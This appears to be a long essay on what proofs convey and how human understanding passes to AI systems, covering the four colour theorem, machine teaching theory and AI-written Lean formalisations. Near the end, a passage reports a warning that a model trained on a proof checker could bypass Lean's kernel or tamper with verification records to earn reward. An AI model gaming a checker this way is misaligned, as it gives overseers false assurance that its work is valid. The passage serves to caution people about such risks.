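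A country with four neighbours takes more work. Suppose its neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. Start at the red neighbour and collect every country we can reach through only red and green ones. If the green neighbour is not in this group, swap red and green throughout the group. The red neighbour turns green, and red is free for the country in the middle. If the green neighbour is in the group, the group contains a chain of countries that cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one. We can then swap blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side, which frees blue.

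Next, we give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. Euler's formula implies that all the charges add up to more than zero, so some country must have five neighbours or fewer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he could rule out five as well, which would have completed the proof. Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later.

Later mathematicians replaced the country with five neighbours by a list of larger clusters of countries, called configurations. The list must have two properties:

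- It is unavoidable: any map that could be the smallest counterexample contains at least one configuration on the list.
- Each configuration is reducible: if the rest of the map has a four-colouring, then so does the whole map, perhaps after some colour swaps.

If a list of configurations is unavoidable and every configuration on it is reducible, a smallest counterexample to the four colour theorem would have to contain a configuration that it can't contain. To show that the list is unavoidable, mathematicians give each country a charge, move the charges between nearby countries by fixed rules, and show that wherever some positive charge remains, a configuration from the list is close by. To show that a configuration is reducible, a computer goes through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, even if those that differ only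 in which colour is which count as one.

Appel and Haken's list had 1,482 configurations. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced this to 633 in 1997. The newest proof, in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), uses more than 8,200. Inoue and colleagues needed more because they proved something stronger, that large maps contain many separate places where a reduction is possible, which gives a much faster way to colour a map. Their programs handle more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by grouping them, and take a couple of hours on a 256-core machine. They write that no human needs to look at the configurations, and that every correct proof of the theorem so far has used computers.

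People have learned something from these proofs. The plan fits on a page, and Inoue and colleagues understood it well enough to adapt it. The plan explains why a suitable list would prove the theorem, but it gives no reason to expect that such a list exists. We know that one does because programs found and checked it. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), Robin Thomas, who had helped to shorten the list, still wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

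### What kind of knowledge does a computer's proof give?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko denied that mathematicians had proved the four-color theorem (4CT). Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote his reason: "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". He thought that proofs should be surveyable, meaning that a person can understand and verify the whole proof. In his view, Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their argument with a computer experiment, so people knew the theorem from empirical evidence, as they know results in physics, and not a priori, by reasoning alone.

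Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that people have calculated correctly. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. In 1998 Tyler Burge compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof who remembers having proved a lemma relies on that memory, and we wouldn't call this an experiment. Requiring proofs to be surveyable would also rule out too much. Tanswell and Berg point out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although it runs to thousands of pages that no individual can survey. They also doubt that 1,482 cases are beyond human patience, given that the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.

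Language models have reopened the argument. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each stage, but nobody can follow a language model's computation that way. Tanswell and Berg argue that a proof from a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes, because we can't be confident that it has learned the same concepts mathematicians use. They don't think checking the proof solves this, whether a person or a computer does it.

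A defender of Burge could answer that the justification for a formal proof comes from the kernel, whose workings people do understand, no matter what produced the proof. This seems right if people have checked that the formal statement means what they intended. If a language model also wrote the statement, Tanswell and Berg's worry about its concepts still applies.

All of this is about whether people are entitled to be certain. Thurston thought the critics mainly wanted understanding. That doesn't fit Tymoczko very well, because he was arguing about what counts as a proof, but later events favour Thurston's reading. In 2008 Georges Gonthier published a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which removed most of the remaining grounds for doubt. If doubt had been the main problem, the dissatisfaction should have ended there. Yet Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New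 Proof* (2026) still treats the theorem as one of the most famous cases in which dissatisfaction has outlasted a proof. The new proof itself is weaker evidence for Thurston's reading, because its main aim was a faster way to colour maps.

### A single bit

The machine-found proofs of 2026 drew similar complaints. When a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton respond to OpenAI's release of 722 machine-written manuscripts the month before. They argue that a machine-verified proof can transmit only "a single bit", verified or not verified. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that proof is a social process, in which a theorem becomes established as people read, criticise, generalise and reuse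 it. They now add that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof at all. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, draw the related conclusion that a proof can be formally correct without having epistemic value, and vice versa.

DeMillo and Lipton question even the checker's verdict on whether a proof is valid. They report that during 2026 Lean accepted some invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving numbers or tripling them and adding one. Independent checking programs missed the errors too. Such bugs are a reason to repair the checkers and run several of them, but they don't affect how much a correct proof can teach.

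The kernel's verdict conveys a single bit, and a zero-knowledge proof conveys little more, but a published formal proof conveys more than that. Goldwasser and colleagues begin their paper by noting that a proof usually contains more than the single bit of whether the statement is true. For example, the usual way to prove that a graph has a round trip through every dot is to show the trip. Likewise, anyone who has a formal proof can use it to convince someone else, reuse one of its lemmas in another proof, or delete an assumption and see which steps the kernel now rejects, which is a first step toward seeing where the proof would fail. DeMillo and Lipton are closer to right about what a person learns from reading such a proof unaided.

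### Knowledge as what the verifier can compute

Zero-knowledge theory and the abilities account of understanding are both about what someone can do after seeing a proof, which makes the theory useful as a limiting case. After 100 rounds with the boxes, a verifier can't explain a step of the hidden proof, and it can't rebuild or adapt the proof. The simulator shows that more rounds won't help.

The verifier may still benefit from the proof. A mathematician who knows that a theorem is true, and that it has a proof below a certain length, can stop looking for counterexamples. The theory does not count this benefit because the simulator may assume that the statement is true.

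A bigger difference is that saving the learner work doesn't count as conveying knowledge under the theory, which assumes that the verifier already has whatever it could compute in a reasonable time. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, contrasts two ways of finding the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. One is to add them up. The other is to write the list forwards and then backwards underneath, so that each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, and halve the total. A computer can add 100 numbers instantly, so under the theory a teacher who shows a class the second method conveys no knowledge. But a pupil who has understood it can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in their head. Much of what schools teach would count as zero-knowledge in this sense, since a pupil with a computer and enough time could have worked it out.

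The theory can also overestimate how much a proof teaches. A long formal proof counts as a great deal of knowledge if the verifier could not have found it alone, because the verifier can now convince anyone else. But a person with the file may only be able to run the checker on it again.

Both differences arise because the verifier in the theory can be any program that runs in a reasonable time. People can compute far less than such a program, and how much they learn from a proof depends on what they already know.

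## Why does the same explanation teach one learner and not another?

An explanation narrows what a learner considers possible, so its effect depends on what the learner considered possible before. Computer scientists have worked this out exactly for a very simple kind of teaching, where the teacher can only show examples. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) start with a learner who has a list of rules that might be right and a teacher who knows which one is. Each example is an object with a label, such as "in" or "out", and the learner crosses off every rule that gets the label wrong, until one rule is left.

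Some rules take more examples to teach than others. The teaching dimension of a list of rules is the number of examples in the shortest lesson for its hardest rule. A lesson has to work for every learner who crosses off the rules that the examples contradict. Without this condition, the teacher and learner could agree on a code in advance, such as showing object 7 to mean "rule 7", and one example would always be enough.

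### A boundary among 1,024 points

Suppose a learner knows that a rule splits a row of points, numbered 1 to 1,024, at a threshold. The threshold and all later points are in, and all earlier points are out. If the threshold is 401, two examples teach it: 400 is out and 401 is in.

A learner who has no teacher but can ask about any point needs ten questions, because there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible thresholds and each answer halves the number left. A learner who relies on random examples must wait until both 400 and 401 have come up, which takes 1,536 examples on average. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses a similar comparison to argue that teaching needs its own theory. Goldman and Kearns point out that the learner's own questions can never beat the best lesson, because any questions that identify the threshold would, together with their answers, make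 up a lesson.

The same two examples teach less to a learner who thinks the rule is an interval, with a first point and a last point. They fix the first point at 401, but the last could be anywhere from 401 to 1,024, which leaves 624 candidates. This learner may need ten more questions to find the right one. A third example, "1,024 is in", would have settled it. An interval in the middle of the row generally takes four examples, two at each end. The examples were true and neither learner made a mistake, but a teacher with only the first learner in mind would think the lesson was complete.

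A single extra possibility can make a much bigger difference. If the learner knows that exactly one of 1,024 points is an exception, the teacher only has to show that point. If the learner thinks there may be one exception or none, and there is none, the teacher has to show all 1,024 points, because each one rules out only itself as the exception.

A human teacher would say "there are no exceptions", and a trusting learner would accept it. Telling the interval learner that the rule is a threshold would likewise cut the 624 candidates to one. The basic theory leaves out such remarks, though Goldman and Kearns mention work by others that lets the teacher add a little trusted information. Explanations of proofs rely heavily on these remarks. For example, a reader advised to treat lists of p as McKay treated pairs knows where to look.

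### Learners who expect to be taught

Goldman and Kearns's learner draws no conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples, but people do. Suppose a teacher is thinking of either "even numbers" or "powers of two" and can show only 6 or 8. If the teacher shows 8, both rules fit. But a teacher thinking of even numbers would probably have shown 6, which isn't a power of two, so the learner has reason to guess powers of two.

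Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turn this into a pair of equations, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(teacher shows example, given rule) ∝ P(learner believes rule, given example)

P(learner believes rule, given example) ∝ P(teacher shows example, given rule) × P(rule)

Each equation depends on the other, so we can solve them by going back and forth:

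1. If the teacher picked at random from the numbers that fit, 8 would come up half the time for even numbers and always for powers of two. A learner with no prior preference would then give powers of two a probability of 2/3.
2. For a teacher of even numbers, showing 6 would make the learner certain, while showing 8 would leave the right rule with a probability of 1/3. In proportion, this teacher shows 8 only a quarter of the time.
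3. A learner who knows this raises the probability of powers of two to 4/5. Another round gives 6/7, and further rounds approach certainty.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about rectangles hidden on a board. Under Goldman and Kearns's rules, teaching a rectangle on a grid takes up to six examples: two opposite corners, and a point just outside each side. If the learner expects a helpful teacher, the two corners may be enough. Allowing for area, the 18 students who played the teacher placed 87% of their points inside the rectangle in corners, and 97% of their points outside it close to its edge.

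When students had to guess a rectangle from two points inside it, those who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to guess one with the points in its corners. Students who had picked the points themselves did not. A computer had actually placed the first group's points in set patterns, but those students read a purpose into them because they expected one. Readers can also read a purpose into a machine's proof that has no plan behind it.

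Programs can also use patterns in the examples people choose when they teach. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught text patterns by giving strings that did or did not match. It reports that their examples came in clusters and shows how a learning algorithm can take account of this. But relying on a teacher's choices is risky when the teacher misjudges the learner. Shafto and colleagues note that always choosing the theoretically best example works only if the teacher knows exactly how the learner reasons. Their model therefore lets the teacher sometimes choose good examples that are not the best.

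### When teacher and learner see different things

So far, the teacher and the learner have seen the same points. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), each student sees the teacher's examples through their own transformation, while the labels stay the same. Suppose a student sees only which block of ten a point belongs to (1 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on). The teacher can still teach a threshold at 401, where a block begins, but can't teach one at 406 with any lesson, because points 405 and 406 have different labels and look identical to the student.

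In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) study a milder mismatch, in which no information is lost but the teacher doesn't know how its view corresponds to the learner's. The teacher and learner are both programs that turn an image into a list of numbers, but they produce different lists for the same image. The learner multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get an answer, and adjusts its weights after every example. The teacher can't see these weights, but it can test the learner.

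If the teacher's lists have 24 numbers, 24 suitably different questions with numerical answers give 24 equations in 24 unknowns. Solving them produces a virtual learner, a set of weights for the teacher's own lists that would give the same answers. The teacher then looks for the example that would bring this virtual learner closest to the target. Let v be its present weights and v* the target weights. An example changes v to v − ηg, where g depends on the example and η is the size of the learner's steps. The squared distance to the target becomes

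‖v − v*‖² − 2η⟨v − v*, g⟩ + η²‖g‖²

The middle term favours examples that move the learner towards the target, and the last counts against those that move it too far.

If the learner answers only yes or no, the teacher can't recover the learner's weights exactly. To approximate them, the teacher needs many more questions and must know the weights' overall size in advance. Liu and colleagues model forgetting as a random disturbance after each example. A teacher that knows only where a forgetful learner started will lose track of it, so this learner also needs repeated exams.

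Liu and colleagues tested the method on handwritten 7s and 9s. A learner whose teacher saw only its yes-or-no answers improved about as fast as one whose teacher could see everything. It was ahead at first but fell behind later, as errors in the virtual learner mattered more. Both teachers started with easy images and moved on to harder ones. The comparison counted only the teaching examples, not the exams.

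### What a reader brings to a proof

These numbers don't carry over to proofs, because nobody reads a proof by crossing rules off a list. But readers of proofs also differ in what they start with: the lemmas they know, the size of the steps they can fill in, and how much they can keep in mind at once. Machines differ from people in all three.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests judging how understandable a proof is partly by its length, not counting definitions and results already in a shared library. This fits Thurston's experience that topologists and analysts found different parts of his proof easy.

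One concept can save a reader a lot of work. *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (Venkatesh, 2025) gives an example. Mathematicians can define the distance between two functions so that functions behave like points in space. Suppose f is at most 1 away from g, and g is at most 1 away from h. Then f is at most 2 away from h, and if the distance is exactly 2, g must be halfway between them. This is obvious to anyone who pictures three points, but a reader without the concept has to work through inequalities between integrals.

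The size of the steps is a separate matter. Venkatesh quotes a 1965 paper by John Robinson, a pioneer of automated proof, which says that proofs traditionally used steps a person could grasp "in a single intellectual act". Robinson saw little reason for computers to keep to this limit. William McCune later used a program to prove that a single equation is enough to define a group:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

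One can easily check that every group satisfies this equation, since z · z⁻¹ is 1 and nearly everything else cancels. The program proved the converse, that any multiplication and inverse satisfying the equation form a group. Its proof is only about thirty lines long, but Venkatesh prints the first three and challenges readers to work out how each leads to the next. Smaller steps would be easier to follow individually, but there would be too many to manage.

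Limits on memory also affect which ideas seem natural. DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved the problem of finding all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. For a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the divisor alternates between 3 and 1. The only solution is a = b = 1.

AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1. Call this number m. From there the problem has a short proof:

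1. The number −ab is 1 more than −m, so it leaves remainder 1.
2. The remainders of a, a², a³ and so on repeat in a cycle that includes 1, and so do those of b. Choose a large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave 1.
3. Then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves the same remainder as −b, because multiplying either by a gives 1. Likewise, bⁿ⁻¹ leaves the same remainder as −a. So m divides both aⁿ⁻¹ + b and bⁿ⁻¹ + a.
4. Since the greatest common divisor no longer changes, m also divides aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, and therefore 1 + b and 1 + a.
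5. So ab + 1 is no bigger than b + 1 or a + 1, which forces a and b to be 1.

A reader can check all this without knowing why someone would think of ab + 1. Venkatesh's own solution shows where it comes from. He looked at remainders after division by one prime at a time, as he does with many problems in number theory, and ran into trouble with the primes that divide ab + 1. Primes suit him because their remainders allow division as well as addition and multiplication, so he can reuse school algebra and has less to remember. AlphaProof has different limits on time and memory, and he sees no particular reason why primes should suit it. In this case, a trained number theorist can easily translate between the two approaches.

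### Tapping out a tune

Experts could make up for such differences if they knew what their readers lacked, but they often misjudge it. The psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and estimate how often listeners would name the song, and their estimates were far too high. Kruger and colleagues, who discuss the experiment in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), explain that the tappers experienced the song so richly that they found it hard to set that experience aside when judging what listeners could hear. In the paper's own experiments, people overestimated how well their e-mails conveyed emotion and tone.

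These experiments didn't involve mathematics, but Thurston's remark about a "helical wobble" looks like a similar case, since he could presumably see what he meant. Venkatesh describes the difficulty from the writer's side. He thinks of a group as a "muddle" of examples, properties and pictures, which works well for him but he can't communicate clearly. The axioms are easy to communicate, but they are lifeless until a listener works to bring them to life.

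He writes that conversation helps because two people can arrive at a shared picture even when each speaks vaguely. Their questions serve the same purpose as the exams given by the teacher in Liu and colleagues' work, which is one reason to expect more from a good AI tutor than from a printed proof.

### Could mathematicians stop understanding one another?

Venkatesh thinks it possible that machine reasoning will completely change the concepts of mathematics. A mathematician of today and one of the near future might then find each other "almost mutually unintelligible, at least without a great effort". His reason is that concepts and machines both save mental effort, so people who have the machines may stop needing some of the concepts. For example, an appendix to one of his papers builds an elaborate set of concepts to determine whether a single sign is positive or negative. He likes the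 appendix, but he and his co-author would not have written it if a machine could have found the sign.

Mathematicians have drifted apart before, without machines being involved. The QR algorithm, a standard way to calculate certain numbers associated with a matrix (a table of numbers), is fundamental in applied mathematics. It starts from a fact equivalent to a theorem Venkatesh learned as a pure mathematician, yet his informal polling suggests that very few pure mathematicians know the algorithm. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, solved a problem of Gauss's, but mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. Venkatesh attributes this to Heegner being an outsider, to imprecise passages in the older work he used, and perhaps to that work's unfashionable style. These cases make the forecast plausible, but in each one somebody eventually explained the work in terms the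 other mathematicians could understand.

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, thinks events have already proved Venkatesh right. His evidence is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. As far as he knew, nobody had yet read all 166 pages. But an unread proof need not contain new concepts, and Gamburd himself says that the machine built its strategy from a human research programme. He also reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on a closely related proof with AI assistance, explained its main ideas to Terence Tao by phone in half an hour.

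There is a good case that the concepts people and machines use will stay close, since today's machines learn mathematics largely from what people have written and work on many of the same problems. In the discussion that Quanta Magazine recorded, Alex Kontorovich said that an AI system had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős's about distances between points, and that a week later people used its techniques to settle a different problem, which they could hardly have done without understanding them. Letovsky suggests that useful concepts may be the ones that make mathematics as a whole shorter to write down. If so, people and machines might arrive at many of the same ones, though a machine with more memory has less need to keep things short.

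However, shared concepts don't guarantee readable proofs. Training on human texts can give a machine the lemmas that people know without their limits on memory and step size. Gamburd points out that provers in training are rewarded mainly for proofs that pass a proof checker, whether or not a person could read them. McCune's thirty-line proof uses only multiplication and inverses, yet it is almost impossible to follow.

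## How does a human expert's understanding reach a machine?

Machines have learned most of their mathematics from people, through papers, formal proofs, worked solutions and conversation. A machine might learn to quote a result, follow a method, or extend the method to problems its teachers never considered. It is often hard to tell which, because a machine may be able to solve a problem mostly from memory if a similar solution has been published.

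### Published text

To learn to predict text, a language model reads the beginning of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more likely. If the model gave that word a probability of q, the penalty is −ln q, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2 and 4.6 for 1/100. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous amount of text.

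Suppose one of the passages is McKay's proof of Cauchy's theorem. The model can lower its penalty by learning that lists with product 1 come up soon after the theorem. If the passage includes the p = 2 argument, the model can also learn that a writer who has just counted pairs may go on to longer lists, and this pattern could help it with other proofs. Without the p = 2 argument, the model has much less to generalise from.

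Published papers leave out much more than that. In *Learning the Mathematical Process* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that research papers rarely describe the thinking or the false steps behind a proof. He has sometimes spent weeks on a theorem and written up only the last day's work. Bessis says he never wrote up his best theorem. It came to him while he was preparing a conference talk, and he had time only to add an informal remark at the bottom of the last slide. He now thinks that claiming the result removed other people's incentive to write it up.

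Fortnow imagines giving every mathematician a camera and feeding all their conversations and failed ideas to a learning system. He doubts this would be enough, because most breakthroughs happen in people's heads and mathematicians can rarely explain afterwards where a clever idea came from. One reader replied that Terence Tao has called for a database of failed attempts, and another pointed to videos in which Gowers records himself solving problems. Both would preserve some false starts, but not the thoughts that mathematicians don't notice having.

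A third reader quoted the computer scientist Peter Shor, who had observed that language models did very well on questions with many solutions online and usually failed on questions with only one or two. That pattern would fit a machine that had learned results and standard methods but could do little to extend them. This description no longer fits the strongest models, which have since proved theorems nobody had proved before, although published text was only part of their training.

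### Formal proofs and blueprints

Formalisation requires someone to supply everything a paper leaves out. For a large proof, people usually start with a blueprint, a document that divides the argument into small statements and records which depend on which. Different people can then work on different statements at the same time.

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, challenged the Lean community to formalise a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He wasn't entirely sure of the proof. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Johan Commelin worried that he might spend two years on the project only to hear that everybody already knew the theorem, because Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to publicly vouch for the work's importance. Commelin (2022) announced the completion of the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, on 14 July 2022.

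In *Various Math Items*, Peter Woit admits he was wrong to think it very unlikely that a computer could check such a proof. He had expected the project to benefit people by making them spell out the argument carefully enough to check it themselves, and it did. After the first half-year, Scholze said he had learned that his own proof works because one step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The points with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1 form a non-convex shape, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to it but their midpoint, (½, ½), does not, since the sum there is about 1.41. Commelin had also found a simpler, explicit replacement for one of the proof's more complicated ingredients.

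Formalisation can also show an author that a proof is missing. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist, describes submitting a paper on magic squares to a number theory journal, where a reviewer suggested formalising it. AI agents did most of the typing, but to formalise the last step Fukui had to state a claim his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it.

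In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the machine gained much less than the people did. Verifying the proof did not change Lean's kernel, but the project produced a collection of formal definitions and lemmas that later projects could reuse and later models could train on.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Computational Complexity (2026) points out that by 2026 people could have AI generate Lean code instead of writing it themselves. In September Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents, copies of the model Claude working in parallel, wrote the proof's more than 13 million lines in 11 days. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, who set up the run, occasionally told the agents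 what to do first.

The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects. In outline, a solution of Fermat's equation would produce a curve with strange properties. Wiles's argument shows that this curve would correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. By a theorem of Ken Ribet's, there would then also be a modular form of a type that does not exist.

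The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab that helped build the platform, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. This tree resembles the tree of goals that Hamami and Morris think a reader must grasp, except that it was shared and no single agent had to hold all of it. About five hours after the agents finished the part based on Barry Mazur's work, one of them, prompted by a human reviewer's remark, read back through the statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments they had followed.

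Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* prints excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and some look like more than copying. In one, an agent works out why a statement assumes that a prime p is not 2. The argument has to recover the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix A from traces, where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The formula is

det A = ((tr A)² − tr(A²)) / 2

and in arithmetic modulo 2 it is impossible to divide by 2. Seeing which assumption carries which step is one of the abilities that go with understanding a proof. Another agent finished in just over two hours a step that the project had expected to take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise", which suggests that it could adapt its own work to a new problem.

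The excerpts also show mistakes. On the last evening, an agent found that it had approved a false lemma. The lemma's proof assumed that two things must be equal if multiplying each by r gives the same result. That fails on a clock, where doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6, and it failed here for a similar reason. Another agent had objected to the lemma. Less than three hours before, an agent had caught the same kind of mistake in its own work. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them, so they show what the agents could sometimes do but not how often they did it.

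Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise a more modern proof, compiled the code and ran the standard checks. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the formalisation follows the early literature faithfully and that we learn essentially no mathematics from it. He also promised his funders a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce one.

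Some of the intermediate theorems are narrower than their names suggest. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it is based on. He found no mathematical errors, but some results covered only the special curves that come up in Fermat's problem. A mathematician who wants the general version of one of these results would have to extend the proof. However, Buzzard told Anthropic that the products of such runs are "now robust enough to be built upon".

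So far other people have had trouble building on this one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, does not accept reviews by AI and that its human reviewers are reluctant to review AI-written code. Farmer's *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that proof assistants put certification ahead of communication, which may be part of the reason. An expert may put a good reason for a definition into a blueprint, but Lean requires only the definition.

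### Errors in the enormous theorem

A machine that only transcribes a proof will get stuck where the proof is wrong, so errors in the source help test whether a machine can do more than transcribe. The company Axiom Math ran into several errors when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

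Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the staff gave the agents an initial blueprint. The formal proof follows the original one. Most of the problems found were minor, such as misprints or missing assumptions, but there were also 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

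The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, reports that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. The theorem is still true, and Axiom has given it a new proof. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), one counterexample was PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Huxiu also reports that the repair used a new theorem that Axiom proved with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on Solomon's 1976 work.

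Part of the literature was wrong in this case, so it did not contain the whole method. Someone had to see where the argument failed and find another one. But Axiom's mathematicians and two veterans of the classification took part, so the episode is better evidence of what people and machines can do together than of what the machines had learned.

### Solutions, marks and corrections

Experts also write material specifically for machines to learn from. A model can train on a full solution like any other text. Experts can also write a marking guide and grade a model's attempts. A second model then learns to predict the grades and can mark many more attempts than the experts have time for. A correction can be more specific than a grade. If a model wrongly extends McKay's proof from primes to 4, an expert can point to the list (a, b, a, b), where the argument breaks down. A model would not see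 this mistake in a published proof for primes.

Much of what the expert knows still gets lost. A grade of 3 out of 7 does not record why the expert took marks off, and a guide based on the usual solution may undervalue an unusual one. The guide also covers only the problems it was written for.

Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A reader of Fortnow's post quoted Google's statement that it had given Gemini a curated collection of high-quality solutions and general hints on how to approach such problems. The reader objected that a human contestant would just get the test. The objection seems a little unfair, since contestants usually prepare for years with past solutions and a coach's advice. But we cannot tell from Gemini's score alone how much the solutions or the hints contributed, or whether they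 would help with problems unlike contest problems.

### Guidance during the work

An expert can also steer a model while it works. Peng's remarks about priorities were a very light form of this. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge gave their models much more guidance in their 2026 work on equations for fluids. They proved that solutions of several such equations, including Euler's equations for a fluid without friction, can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, meaning that a flow that starts out smooth breaks down within a finite time. Alpöge also brought a method he hoped to transfer to his later work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

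Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups with a rough force. He and Alpöge started from this programme and used language models to extend it to smooth forces. For most of a year they made slow progress, working through the literature and improving preliminary results. The results for Euler's equations came on 15 August, and they verified the proof in Lean a week later.

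The models had therefore been given a strategy that experts already considered promising, and with help they took it further than its inventors had. Two specialists chose problems and judged answers throughout, so it is harder to say how much of the extension was the models' own work. Buckmaster described the first machine-written version as the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and even after Lean had accepted it, he and Alpöge had to work around the clock to understand it.

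Guidance can also be hard for outsiders to see. Buckmaster says OpenAI researchers first told him that the model behind their Navier–Stokes proof had received only the statement of the problem. He says it then emerged that a team had first given the model easier problems, including Euler's equations. He had not seen the proof and does not claim to know how the model found it. But if his account is right, the team passed on some of its understanding by choosing the order of the problems, even if nobody explained any mathematics to the model.

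### Learning from a proof checker

A model can also improve without any human explanation, through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. A simple version with a proof checker works like this:

1. The model receives a formal statement and writes several attempts at a proof.
2. The checker accepts or rejects each attempt. An accepted attempt scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0.
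3. The training program subtracts the average score for that statement from each attempt's score. It then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.
4. The process repeats with other statements, which can become harder as the model improves.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt counts as 0 and the model learns nothing. The statements therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, but not always.

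The two successes could be the two proofs about sums of squares. Each would score +0.75, although only the Gaussian proof lets a reader see why the theorem holds. The algebraic proof may even become the more common one, because Lean can expand brackets automatically and there is less to get wrong. Among the failures, an attempt with a brilliant idea and one small slip scores −0.25, the same as nonsense, whereas a teacher would tell a student which was which. The checker doesn't reward clarity, though developers can add rewards that do.

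Some human understanding still reaches the model indirectly. The model has usually trained on text beforehand, and people chose the definitions in Lean's library and many of the statements to prove. But the methods it develops during this training need not come from people. AlphaProof learned partly in this way, and its use of remainders modulo ab + 1 is consistent with this, since nothing in its reward favoured primes. Such a system has learned to solve new problems, but its success is weak evidence that it got that ability from human experts.

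A model can earn the reward without showing mathematical ability, because the reward goes to whatever gets past the checker. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, warns that AI might use Lean's flexibility to bypass the kernel or tamper with the files that record what the kernel has checked. During training, a model that found such a loophole would earn the same reward as one that found a proof, and would become more likely to use the loophole again. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

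## Does a machine's explanation report how it reached the result?

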